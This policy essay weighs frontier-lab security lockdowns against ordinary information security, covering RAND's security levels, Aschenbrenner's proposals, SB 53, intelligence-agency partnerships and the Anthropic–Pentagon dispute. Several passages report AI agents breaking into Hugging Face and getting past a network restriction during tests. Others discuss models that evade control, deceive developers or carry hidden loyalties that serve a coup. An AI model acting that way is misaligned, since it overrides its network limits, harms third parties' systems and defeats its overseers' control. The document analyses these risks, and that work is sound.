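1. Does the reason for it lie in what the model can do, or in who the enemy is?
2. Does it suspend rules that otherwise bind, such as employment law, due process or duties of disclosure?
3. Who decides, and can anyone contest the decision?
4. When does it end?

The question about suspended rules matters most, because securitization in the Copenhagen School's sense requires exceptional measures. The answer also affects how much the end date matters, since a permanent power to imprison people for talking about their work needs a much stronger justification than a permanent lock on a server room.

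A security team has to know who might attack, and RAND's security levels depend on this, so naming an enemy can be legitimate. It becomes a problem when the enemy's identity replaces evidence about a particular person or measure, for instance when a lab distrusts an engineer because of where she was born.

A measure can be extraordinary even when the reason for it is what a technology can do. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapons can be secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. This is largely because of what the weapons can do. In 1979 a federal judge used the act to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb that its writer had based on unclassified sources. American courts almost never forbid publication in advance. The government dropped the case about six months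 later, after other publications had printed similar information.

### Six measures, from ordinary to exceptional

| Measure | Reason usually given | Rules it suspends | Who decides, and who can object | When it ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Storing weights in a few places | A valuable file is easy to copy | None | The lab; staff can complain to managers | When the model isn't worth guarding |
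| A bank's insider-threat programme | Staff can reach other people's money | None | The bank, under a regulator; courts hear disputes | No set date |
| Reporting relationships | Someone could put pressure on staff | Possibly some privacy protections | The lab; courts hear disputes | When the person leaves sensitive work |
| Government clearance | A foreign state or a personal weakness could make someone unreliable | Part of discrimination law; full review by a court | The government; appeals are mostly internal | When the job ends, though the duty of secrecy continues |
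| Prison for disclosure | Disclosure would harm the nation | Part of the freedom to speak | Prosecutors, a judge and a jury | Often no set date |
| A state-run project | The nation must survive or win | Potentially many | The president and a few officials | No set date |

Storing weights centrally is plain information security. It inconveniences researchers, but so does any other decision about where a company keeps its files.

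Banks are a harder case because they monitor people as well as files. They check employees' messages and personal trades. American regulators advise them to make staff in sensitive posts take two consecutive weeks off, so that someone else does their work and may notice a fraud. Federal law also generally bars banks from hiring people convicted of crimes of dishonesty, though the regulator can make exceptions. These measures are intrusive and permanent, but they aren't securitization, because nobody has to claim that the country's survival is at stake and employees keep their ordinary legal rights. A frontier lab could monitor downloads and search door records on the same terms.

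Whether requiring employees to report relationships counts as information security or securitization depends on how the lab words the rule. A lab that requires them to report debts, threats and anyone who seems unusually interested in their work is looking for signs of pressure, while one that requires them to report only friends from China is treating people from one country as enemies. California's constitution protects privacy against private employers as well as the state, so an employee there could challenge either rule in court. She would have a better case against the second, which might also be discriminatory.

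A clearance moves the decision about whom to trust from the employer to the government. The official guidelines cover drinking and debt as well as foreign ties, and much of the process is therefore about conduct. A refusal is hard to contest. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that the board that hears federal employees' appeals couldn't review the reasons for denying a clearance. Employees of government contractors can usually get a hearing before an administrative judge, but they rarely get a court to reconsider the decision. Clearances have existed for so long that they no longer seem exceptional, though they may still seem so to someone who loses a career over evidence she can't see.

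People can be imprisoned for disclosing secrets under two very different kinds of law. Ding, the former Google engineer, was convicted under laws against economic espionage and trade-secret theft, which already apply to every industry and don't require a new emergency. Laws against revealing defence secrets go further, because they can punish someone who leaks to warn the public. When Daniel Ellsberg stood trial for leaking the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, the judge wouldn't let him tell the jury why he had done it. The judge dismissed the case in 1973 because of government misconduct, before the jury reached a verdict. Extending such laws to frontier labs could make a researcher's safety warning a crime.

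A state-run project changes whom the lab answers to. *High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) contrasts commercial AI, which is accountable outwards to regulators and public opinion, with AI built for the state, which is accountable upwards to the state itself. The contrast is too neat, since companies hide things from regulators and legislatures oversee secret programmes, but a state-run lab would still be less accountable to outsiders. The Manhattan Project also shows that secrecy can be hard to end when the emergency does. In 1946 Congress passed a law that replaced the project with a civilian commission but made the special secrecy of atomic information permanent.

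### Security duties that name no enemy

Lawmakers have already required some security without invoking an enemy state. California's SB 53 applies its main duties to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. According to AGORA's database entry on the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), each developer must publish a plan that covers how it protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders. It must follow the plan, review it every year, and publish a justification for any major change within 30 days.

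The law's reason for all this is what a frontier model might do, and its definition of catastrophic risk mentions no country. A risk counts as catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

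SB 53 also limits secrecy. A developer may black out parts of its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. This is a useful model for a lab in lockdown, because an investigator could later check whether the secrecy was justified.

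The duties are weak in other ways. SB 53 sets no minimum level of security, so a lab could publish a modest plan and comply with it. The developer must report stolen weights to the state as a *critical safety incident* only if the theft results in death or injury. A foreign intelligence service could therefore copy a frontier model and run it quietly for years, and this provision would not require the lab to report the theft. The law also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, so a national project might escape some of its requirements.

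The European Union's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the facilities that house them. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply. Under the code, developers should specify which attackers their security is meant to stop, based on what their models can do. These attackers include insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state. The security commitment doesn't apply to a model less capable than one the public can already download. This exemption fits a rationale based on capability, because guarding a model does little good when anyone can get a better one for free.

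The incidents of 2026 gave the labs another reason for security, unrelated to spies. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and another agent got past a network restriction, the company had to protect other people's systems from its own models. To prevent such incidents, a lab needs to limit its agents' network access, give them as few passwords as possible and monitor what they do. These controls would also hinder a human thief, and a lab can adopt them without investigating its researchers' families.

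The incidents are strong evidence that labs need better isolation for tests and training runs. They are weaker evidence for other measures the containment argument might be used to justify, such as armed guards, because an agent that attacks another company hasn't copied itself out of the lab.

The companies chose their own responses to the incidents, including the pauses in training, which is an unsatisfactory way to settle who decides. Under SB 53, a loss of control is a reportable incident if it causes death or injury, and a model's deception of its developer can be one if it happens outside a test designed to elicit it. It is unclear whether the Hugging Face break-in met either condition. Measures can follow the normal rules and still escape outside scrutiny because those rules are limited in scope.

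Securitization doesn't require an enemy state either. A government could declare that rogue AI threatens humanity and use that claim to seize data centres or ban publication. The referent object would be humanity instead of the nation, but the measures would be just as exceptional.

### When one control serves both purposes

One objection is that nobody can separate information security from securitization in practice. A limit on outgoing data stops a Chinese intelligence officer, a criminal and a misaligned model in the same way, regardless of why the lab bought the hardware.

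Two labs can have the same security control for different reasons and with different people responsible for it. Suppose both use the same software to flag unusual downloads. At one lab, a flagged engineer sees the evidence, explains that she was checking an old experiment, and can sue if the lab fires her anyway. At the other, the alert goes to a government office that withdraws the engineer's clearance for reasons it won't disclose, so she can't defend herself properly.

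The reason for a security measure also affects how long it lasts. A lab that restricts access because its model is more dangerous than anything publicly available should relax the restriction once the public has an equivalent model. If it restricts access because China is an adversary, the restriction may continue long after the secret has lost its value.

The objection remains strong where information collected for one purpose can easily serve another. A lab with good employment rules may keep door records and message logs to catch thieves, and a later government may demand them to find whistleblowers. A promise to use the records only against theft won't prevent that. The lab would need to delete records on a schedule and require a court order before handing them over. In an emergency, a government might override even those limits.

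### Aschenbrenner's claim and RAND's

*Lock Down the Labs* closely fits the definition of a securitizing move. Its main referent object is the free world, and the threat is the Chinese Communist Party. *Situational Awareness* puts AI secrets on a par with the blueprints for the B-21 bomber and predicts that failure to protect them will be "irreversible soon", because key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. The proposed remedies, such as prison for leaks, go well beyond an employer's normal powers.

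Aschenbrenner had no official power when he published the essay, so he had to persuade people who did. American officials have since accepted much of his view of China, but they have been slower to adopt his remedies. The partnerships in the June 2026 presidential memorandum are for willing companies, and the White House accord is voluntary. So far, the essay is closer to a securitizing move than to a successful securitization.

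His deadline passed in June 2026. Chinese companies had learned a lot from American models by then, but there is no public proof that a lab leaked the decisive breakthrough he feared. That doesn't prove him wrong, but it shows why an emergency claim should come with a date for reviewing it.

The essay is about more than an enemy. A reader could accept its arguments about proliferation and containment, and the isolated data centre, without accepting the restrictions on staff.

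Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe many of the same measures in RAND's 2026 study of algorithmic insights, but they leave the choice to the lab and don't claim that survival depends on it. This is closer to insurance than to emergency politics, because a lab can buy less protection if the secret is worth less than the cost of protecting it.

Even so, the study's top level contains rules on nationality and private life that few employers could impose on ordinary grounds. A government could copy those rules into a binding order and cite RAND's experts in support, even though the study's own claims are careful.

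### Would just securitization permit a lockdown?

Some securitizations may be right. If a highly lethal disease is spreading, for example, exceptional measures may be the best way to save lives. Floyd adapted the tradition of just war theory to work out when such measures are permissible. She sets five conditions for starting a securitization:

- There is a real threat to the survival or essential character of something, with a high enough probability.
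- The thing under threat deserves protection because it serves basic human needs. A political order must also respect the needs of outsiders.
- Those who act sincerely intend to protect it.
- The expected good is greater than the expected harm, and only the protection of that thing counts as a good.
- The measures have a better chance of success than less harmful alternatives.

The first condition is hard for a lockdown to meet because the threat depends on several uncertain events. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 30 percent chance that AI research will soon be fully automated, a 50 percent chance that a state would then steal the model, and a 20 percent chance that the theft would cause a catastrophe that wouldn't have happened otherwise. The chance of such a catastrophe is then 3 percent. Whether that is high enough is a matter of judgement. Three percent is a lot if billions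 of lives are at stake, but each estimate could be wrong by a wide margin.

The second and third conditions are easier to meet in principle. Humanity and a decent democracy clearly deserve protection, but a company's market share doesn't, and American military superiority counts only if it is needed to protect something that does. A government that talked about human survival mainly to gain control of a profitable industry would fail the third condition, sincerity.

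Proportionality rules out some of the benefits in Aschenbrenner's comparison of ninety percent against nothing. If the aim is to save humanity from a catastrophe, the government can't also count the value of beating China. On the same illustrative figures, a lockdown that halved the chance of theft would lower the risk of catastrophe by 1.5 percentage points. If slower safety research and a higher chance of war raised the risk by 1.5 points, they would cancel that benefit, even without counting the harm to researchers.

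The condition about alternatives is the hardest to meet at present. Labs could still store weights in fewer places, monitor downloads more carefully and report intrusions to an independent body, all within the normal rules. Showing that a lockdown was the best option would be difficult without knowing how well these measures worked. Floyd accepts good evidence that the alternatives would fail, so people don't have to try them all before an exceptional measure becomes permissible. In a later chapter, *When Is Securitization Morally Required?*, she argues that exceptional measures become a duty only once less harmful ones have been tried and failed, except in rare cases such as a missile already in flight.

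Aschenbrenner would say that AI is such an exception, because state-proof security takes years to build. But constructing secure buildings and designing better chips doesn't suspend anyone's rights, so a government can start that work early through an ordinary budget and leave the exceptional powers for later.

While the measures are in force, they must also address only the threat in question, do as little harm as possible while still working, and respect certain human rights. A rule against everyone of Chinese origin would probably fail these conditions, because alarms based on behaviour can find spies while accusing far fewer innocent people. Requiring clearances for fifty people with access to one dangerous method is much more likely to meet them than requiring clearances for a whole company.

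Once the threat is gone, those in charge must end the measures, preferably in public, and repair the damage the measures caused. A lockdown has no obvious end point. It might end when superintelligence arrives, a treaty removes the need for secrecy, or public models catch up, but officials could disagree about whether any of these had happened.

Ian Loader, a criminologist in the same debate, doubts that leaders in an emergency will stop to work through conditions like these. They may also deny that they are doing anything exceptional. Floyd replies that even emergencies often leave some time. In Britain, two weeks passed between the first advice that people with coronavirus symptoms should stay at home and the legal start of lockdown. Frontier labs and governments have had over two years since Aschenbrenner published his essay, so they could agree now on what evidence would justify exceptional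 powers and when those powers would expire.

An expiry date wouldn't guarantee that security measures ended. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets American agencies collect foreigners' messages from American companies, has had one since 2008, and Congress has repeatedly renewed it. But each renewal has forced the government to defend the power in public, and Congress has sometimes added restrictions in return.

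## What intelligence agencies bring to the labs, and what they get

Intelligence agencies know how rival states attack, can investigate people in ways that a company can't, and have decades of practice at guarding secrets. Supporters of a lockdown conclude that the labs can't stop a state without the agencies' help. In return, the government would learn much more about the labs' systems and might gain a say over who uses the best models and for what. The labs have reason to ask what else the government might want from them, because in 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to lift two limits on military use.

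### What a company can't buy

An intelligence agency that has broken into a rival service's network may know which lab the rival is targeting and which supplier it has compromised, whereas a lab knows only about the attacks it detects or hears about from others. The lab can buy reports from security companies and hire former intelligence officers, but the officers' knowledge goes out of date, and the law forbids them to share secrets.

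Only a government can check an applicant's name against secret files, tap a suspect's phone or send a thief to prison. It can do some of this without any partnership, as the conviction of Linwei Ding showed. IFP, the Washington think tank that published Nevo's plan for reaching SL5, cites nuclear power as a precedent for vetting. Companies own most American nuclear plants and must check staff backgrounds, including FBI criminal records, before letting staff into sensitive areas. They also pay for their own armed guards. But federal rules don't require the companies to repel an attack by an enemy state, which remains the government's job. Frontier labs and the government could divide the work the same way under a civilian regulator, with no intelligence agency inside the lab.

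Labs can build walls, but federal law generally bars them from jamming or shooting down drones over their data centres. According to IFP, the government has also kept secret some of its methods for making hardware resist tampering, and the plan would have agencies license or release them.

The argument that labs need government help is strongest for defending against the most capable attackers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects companies to need help from their country's intelligence agencies, especially at SL4 and SL5. He also noted that no company met even SL3 at the time. Labs can do much of what SL3 requires on their own. Government help also doesn't guarantee security, since hackers have stolen from American agencies too.

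### From briefings to a state project

A lab can work with the government at several depths, and leaving gets harder as the partnership deepens.

| Partnership | What the lab gets | What the government gets | How the lab could leave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threat briefings | Warnings about attackers and suppliers | Usually, reports of the lab's own incidents | Stop taking part |
| Clearances for some staff | People who can hear secret warnings | A say in who holds certain jobs | Reassign the jobs, though the staff must still keep the secrets |
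| Government attack tests | A realistic test of its defences | Detailed knowledge of ways into the lab | Stop the tests, though the agency keeps what it learned |
| Classified data centres | State-grade protection for chosen models | Control of the building | Move the models out, if the government agrees |
| A single state project | The state's full protection | Control of the research and its uses | No obvious way |

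Briefings look like the most cost-effective help that agencies can offer. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on consultations with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, ranks the sharing of threat intelligence and incident reports second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. It ranks a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage, which only a government can carry out, first for importance. Staff vetting is not among its ten most important priorities. The study isn't independent of Nevo's plan, because he is one of its senior authors. Three other authors work for a company that sells attack tests and audits to labs, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses.

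A briefing helps only if the lab can act on it. If an agency tells a lab's cleared security chief that a foreign service has corrupted a certain model of network card, the chief has to get the cards replaced without telling uncleared engineers why. The agency can often avoid this problem by leaving out how it knows and declassifying the rest. IFP proposes faster clearances for key staff, as well as regular and emergency threat reports.

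Under the same plan, the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would attack strategically important AI systems every three months. They would exploit software flaws the makers don't know about, physically break in, deceive staff and use real insider logins. Few commercial testers could legally do all of this, and none has a state's full range of tools.

These agencies also collect software flaws to spy on foreigners, and the government has a formal process for deciding which ones to hide from the software's maker. In 2017 hackers used a leaked NSA tool, built on a flaw in Windows, to damage computers around the world. An agency that found a way into a lab might be tempted to keep it secret, so a lab should accept such tests only if the testers must report every flaw they find. IFP would require labs to repair critical flaws quickly, but they can do that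 only if the testers report them.

The government would own the secure data centres IFP proposes and run them with companies, much as the Energy Department does with its national laboratories. Small pilot sites could handle sensitive government work and house a model found to be critical only after it was trained.

Amodei's proposed rules for frontier developers cover briefings and tests. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 adds help with vetting for companies that want it. Nevo's plan extends to government-owned data centres but doesn't merge the labs, and he leaves open whether companies would adopt the tools voluntarily, for some reward or under orders. Aschenbrenner wants clearances too, and he predicts in *Situational Awareness* that the government will start some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Harris and Harris are designing security for such a project.

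### One project or several

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, asked in 2024 whether the West should have just one AGI project. Merging the labs would end the race between them, but it might alarm China into racing harder. It would leave less to guard, but the merged project would be a more tempting target, and a government could improve security at several separate labs instead. Hadshar and Davidson found it hard to tell whether merging would reduce racing or improve security overall. They tentatively opposed a single project, mainly because it would give too few people too much power.

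Whether merging the labs into a single project would improve security depends on how the labs compare. If a state has a 30 percent chance of stealing the model from each of four equally good labs, it has a 76 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A single project would be safer unless merging raised the chance of theft above 76 percent. But if only the leading lab's model is worth stealing, the state's chance before the merger is just 30 percent. Merging would then help only if the project were harder to steal from than the leading lab, even though it would employ more people who knew the secrets.

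Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could concentrate power. Seizing a country has always required many people to cooperate, and soldiers and officials can refuse. AI could weaken that check in three ways. Leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only them. Someone could train a hidden loyalty into a system, which would serve that person even after the army adopted it. A small group could also have sole use of systems far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

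The security of a lockdown would make it harder to plant a hidden loyalty in a model, whether the culprit is a foreign spy or the lab's own chief executive, as long as it also limits what the chief executive can do alone. But the secrecy could make it easier for a small group to keep the best systems to itself, and even more so if there is only a single project. Davidson and his co-authors therefore want several independent bodies to have access to powerful systems and auditors to check models for hidden loyalties. A company could also seize power, and a government that knew what was happening inside the lab might be able to stop it.

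Hastings-Woodhouse designs safeguards for a single US project, without saying whether the United States should have one. Congress would authorize a board of technical experts to block the training of new models or wider permissions for existing ones. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause. One team would estimate the risk of catastrophe separately from the people managing that risk, and another would prepare for events such as stolen weights, foreign attacks and an attempt by insiders to take power. She also wants the project to be free to give up the race if it can't make the system safe.

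These safeguards would be worth having, but they depend on a president who respects them. A president who didn't might try to dismiss the board's members or start a second project outside its control. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a president might be able to create the project under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept defence contracts and control supplies of important materials. Read literally, the Act might allow the government to monopolise the computing power needed for frontier training, which would effectively ban it elsewhere. She adds that people dispute whether this would work in practice, especially without Congress or the courts.

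Belfield proposes sharing control among countries. The United States, its allies and companies would train frontier models together at heavily guarded sites. They would start with a pilot project, increase funding based on its results, and then bring in the remaining projects. Countries would join to get access to advanced chips. Belfield thinks this project could be more legitimate and less open to misuse than one run by a single state or a technology company. That is plausible, since a president who wanted to misuse the system might have to get past allied governments as well as Congress.

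An allied project would also give spies more ways in, just as Britain's mistaken assurance about Klaus Fuchs helped a spy get into the atomic bomb project. Belfield's plan assumes that frontier training will keep needing huge amounts of computing power. He says his proposals would be much less compelling if better methods let much smaller groups catch up.

### Whether the race weakens safety rules

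Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, argue that the push to use AI for national security is already lowering safety standards. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) begins with the question of who decides how much danger is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West follow Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found modern risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy, engineers estimate how many people a technology might kill, and society decides how many deaths it will accept. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people.

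No such limit exists for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West say that labs and AI safety organisations have therefore chosen their own, and have justified loose ones by pointing to a race with China and to speculative dangers to human existence. They also accuse the labs of changing the meaning of technical terms. In older industries, a safety case has to show that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use, sometimes against an exact target. Equipment at the third of four standard safety levels, for example, may fail at most once in every thousand times it is needed. Lab policies aim to avoid catastrophe in general, without a comparable number or a specific use.

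They expect this to harm the armed forces. Officers who believe a model has passed a proper safety test may connect it to military systems and give adversaries new ways into them. Company secrecy and military classification would make the problem hard for outsiders to see. The country would then be easier to attack because of a policy meant to keep it ahead of China.

The point about who decides is a good one, and it also applies to a lockdown, where a few executives and officials would choose how much risk everyone else must run. The dismissal of loss of control as speculative looks weaker now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face during a test. An analysis of the test's intended purpose could easily have missed that danger, so engineers also need to know what a model can do outside its intended use. General capability tests help with this, but they can't show that a model is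 safe enough to choose military targets.

Khlaaf and Myers West mainly object to the use of AI in war, and a lab could reach SL5 without selling anything to the military. Better security would also help with one of their worries, that attackers could tamper with commercial models before the armed forces adopt them. Their argument is stronger if protection comes with conditions, because a lab that depends on the Pentagon for its security would find it harder to refuse Pentagon work.

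In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, criticises a similar bargain, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". This is the belief that a country should drop safety rules because every extra month of speed makes it more secure than the rules would. He thinks this belief rests on three false assumptions.

Abiri disputes the assumption that a lead lasts, arguing that AI spreads too quickly. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. Supporters of a lockdown could reply that better security is meant to slow this spread. Security can limit theft, but it doesn't stop rivals from discovering methods themselves.

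Another is that rules slow companies down a lot. Abiri says that clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty, and he credits environmental standards with creating the carmakers Tesla and BYD. Much of the research he draws on is about environmental regulation. One review he cites found generally small effects on competitiveness, which suggests that such rules do little harm to companies, but not that they speed them up. By contrast, even supporters of the top security levels expect them to slow research.

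The last is that a country without safety rules is more secure overall. Abiri thinks such a country would face more disinformation and cyberattacks, small groups with biological weapons, and eventually AGI that nobody could control. Whether these dangers outweigh the benefit of speed depends on how large each effect is, a comparison that someone who puts speed above any reduction in risk never makes. Suppose that skipping a safety test raises a country's chance of finishing first by 5 percentage points and the chance of a catastrophe by 4. The country should skip the test only if finishing second would be at least four fifths as bad as the catastrophe.

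A lockdown isn't deregulation, though, since a binding security standard is itself a regulation, and Aschenbrenner would accept a 10 percent slowdown at every lab. Abiri's criticism applies when a government protects the labs from spies and also excuses them from safety rules so they can beat China.

### Protection, control and military use in 2026

Anthropic was the first frontier lab to put its models on the government's classified networks, and it had a $200 million Pentagon contract. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) describes how the relationship broke down. Anthropic would not allow its Claude models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon demanded that it permit every lawful use. On February 27, after the company refused, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they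 would remove it from the federal supply chain. Hegseth issued a formal order on March 3. The Pentagon then gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

The government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a term usually associated with foreign sabotage, under two laws. In August a federal court in California rejected the designation under one of them, which requires an adversary's involvement. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says the court also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about how governments should use AI.

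On September 25 an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have good intentions but said that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

In the court's view, Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. Labs build many of their safeguards this way, so the reasoning could apply well beyond surveillance and weapons. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the government's version of Claude after delivery. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the judges found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

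Seventeen former security officials, including former intelligence director Avril Haines, asked the court in October to reconsider. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that they argued no company can keep its safety commitments if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes might lead to a designation. They also said the Pentagon announced its decision before doing the required review.

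The Pentagon also has a reasonable concern, since a commander needs to know that a tool won't refuse a lawful order during an operation. It could have met that concern by ending the contract and buying from someone else. The order goes further by restricting what contractors may use in Pentagon work, although it doesn't ban Anthropic from the rest of the government.

On November 18 the government asked the full appeals court not to rehear the case, according to Foretek (2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

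The dispute was about military use, and the government pursued it with powers meant for protecting its supply chain. That partly supports the critics' fear that labs will be drawn into the national-security state. But the conflict grew out of a sales contract, not threat briefings or help with security, and Anthropic kept its limits, though it suffered serious consequences.

The White House accord of September 29 was instead meant to control the risks from technology companies' own systems, and it left most of that control with the companies. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) describes it as a commitment by the companies to police themselves, which Trump called "morally binding". Anthropic signed it four days after losing in the appeals court, so a lab can evidently fight one part of the government while cooperating with another.

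On October 4 Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new Super Intelligence Force, using his preferred term for artificial intelligence. Clayton is a former Wall Street lawyer with no background in technology. He told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", which is close to the reasoning Abiri attacks. The force's other leaders include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. The force's report is due after 120 days, around the start of February 2027.

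Clayton still wants some oversight of the labs. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he says a company is responsible if its product hacks a website, and that the force is considering mandatory incident reports. This is closer to ordinary regulation than to military control. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) adds that the force will consult consumers, religious groups and public interest organisations, which would be unusual for an intelligence operation.

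Protection from spies seems to be a smaller part of the force's work. After its first meeting, Clayton called state-sponsored espionage a reality that companies and the government must guard against. But Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* lists committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement and accountability, none specifically about guarding the labs' weights or research. An intelligence director in charge could pass warnings to the labs quickly. He would also learn about their failures while working for a president who wants America to stay ahead.

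The Justice Department moved closer to protecting the labs on November 5, when it announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force, with members from the FBI and the department's National Security Division. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) says that it will coordinate investigations into the misuse of AI by foreign states, criminal groups and companies. It will also advise on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", so its instructions combine protection with light regulation. The administration has meanwhile reportedly disbanded the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which the Justice and Commerce Departments set up in 2023 to keep sensitive technology from rival states. The new task force could take over some of that work, although prosecutors mostly act after a theft has occurred.

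### Leaving a partnership

Labs may need the government's help even if the government isn't a safe partner, and a partnership that is safe under one president may not be safe under the next. A lab should therefore ask what it could still refuse after the partnership begins.

A lab's ability to refuse the government's terms depends a great deal on whether its protector is also its customer. If Anthropic had kept its weights in a Pentagon-owned SL5 building in February 2026, the Pentagon could have threatened to shut the company out of the building, or even to keep the model, and refusing its terms would have been much harder. A civilian agency that had no use for the models would have less reason to make such a threat, though it might still take orders from the president. IFP proposes that the Defense Department or the Energy Department lead construction of the secure data centres. The Energy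 Department looks like the better choice on this point, but it isn't neutral, because it also builds nuclear weapons.

A lab can stop attending briefings at any time, but the agency will still know the weaknesses its testers found. Leaving also puts the lab at a greater disadvantage if its competitors stay and keep receiving warnings. The government has more freedom to leave, as the Pentagon showed when it gave itself 180 days to remove Claude.

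Written terms could make the relationship more equal. Each programme could have an end date, testers could delete their results once the lab had fixed the flaws, and the government could agree that a dispute about use won't affect protection. A court would have to be able to enforce these terms even when the details were secret. The lab could also keep a copy of its weights outside the government's building, but it would then have to defend that copy against foreign states by itself, which is the problem it went to the government to solve.

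## Whether a rival treated as a spy can cooperate on AI safety

An AI system that escapes its developers' control could do harm in any country, so the United States and China have a reason to work together on safety despite their rivalry. Locking down American labs treats China as a thief, which critics think makes cooperation less likely. That claim got a partial test in 2026, when the two governments agreed to AI talks in the middle of a dispute about spying.

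### The trust objection

Rivals can cooperate on AI safety only if their officials and researchers meet and believe some of what they hear. A lockdown prevents many of those meetings and shows the other country that it is regarded as an enemy. That country then tightens its own secrecy, each side sees the other's precautions as a sign of bad intentions, and an agreement that would have protected both becomes harder to reach. If this is right, better security could make the world less safe even if it prevented all theft.

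Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, warned with Stephen Cave in 2018 that talk of an AI race could do damage even if nobody was racing, because it discourages dialogue and may start the race it describes. Abiri lists Ó hÉigeartaigh's later paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), among works that challenge the idea of an AI arms race.

In 2024 Dario Amodei suggested that an alliance of democracies should take a clear lead in AI and then offer other countries a share of the benefits. The physicist Max Tegmark replied in *The Hopium Wars* that nobody knows how to control AGI, so the winner of such a race would lose too. He would rather see the United States and China each impose safety standards at home, out of self-interest, and then press other countries to follow, a plan that needs little trust at the start.

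Kerry McInerney, also at Cambridge, argues in *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024) that American talk of an AI arms race revives old racist images of China and turns a rivalry between governments into a clash of civilisations. Someone who accepts that picture will see little point in negotiating, whatever China offers.

All three write mainly about racing and the language used to describe it. A lab can keep its weights in a guarded building without racing or using that language, so their arguments apply more to Aschenbrenner's essay than to RAND's security levels.

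Trust may also matter less than the objection assumes. Abiri quotes Huw Roberts and colleagues, who say that cooperation depends on "states' threat perceptions, levels of trust and alignment of interests". Countries that distrust each other might still cooperate if both gain and neither has to rely much on the other's word.

### Nuclear safety between countries that spied on each other

In the early 1960s the United States told the Soviet Union about the *permissive action link*, a new kind of lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from detonating unless someone enters the right code. The lock stops a thief or a rogue officer from using the weapon, so Americans would be safer if Soviet weapons had it too. The two countries were spying on each other intensively at the time. In 1962 they exchanged Rudolf Abel, a Soviet spy, for the pilot of an American spy plane, and later that year they came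 close to war over Cuba.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding examines this history in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) draws on his work to explain that both sides could see the benefit, and that the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing weapon secrets. Soviet engineers could judge the idea for themselves and build their own locks, so they didn't need to trust the Americans.

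China asked for similar help in the 1990s, and the Clinton administration refused. By then engineers had built the locks deep into American weapons, and officials feared that explaining the locks would reveal too much about the weapons' design. Complexity is central to Ding's account because a government can pass on a simple idea in a speech, while passing on a complicated technology usually takes long contact between experts, which requires trust.

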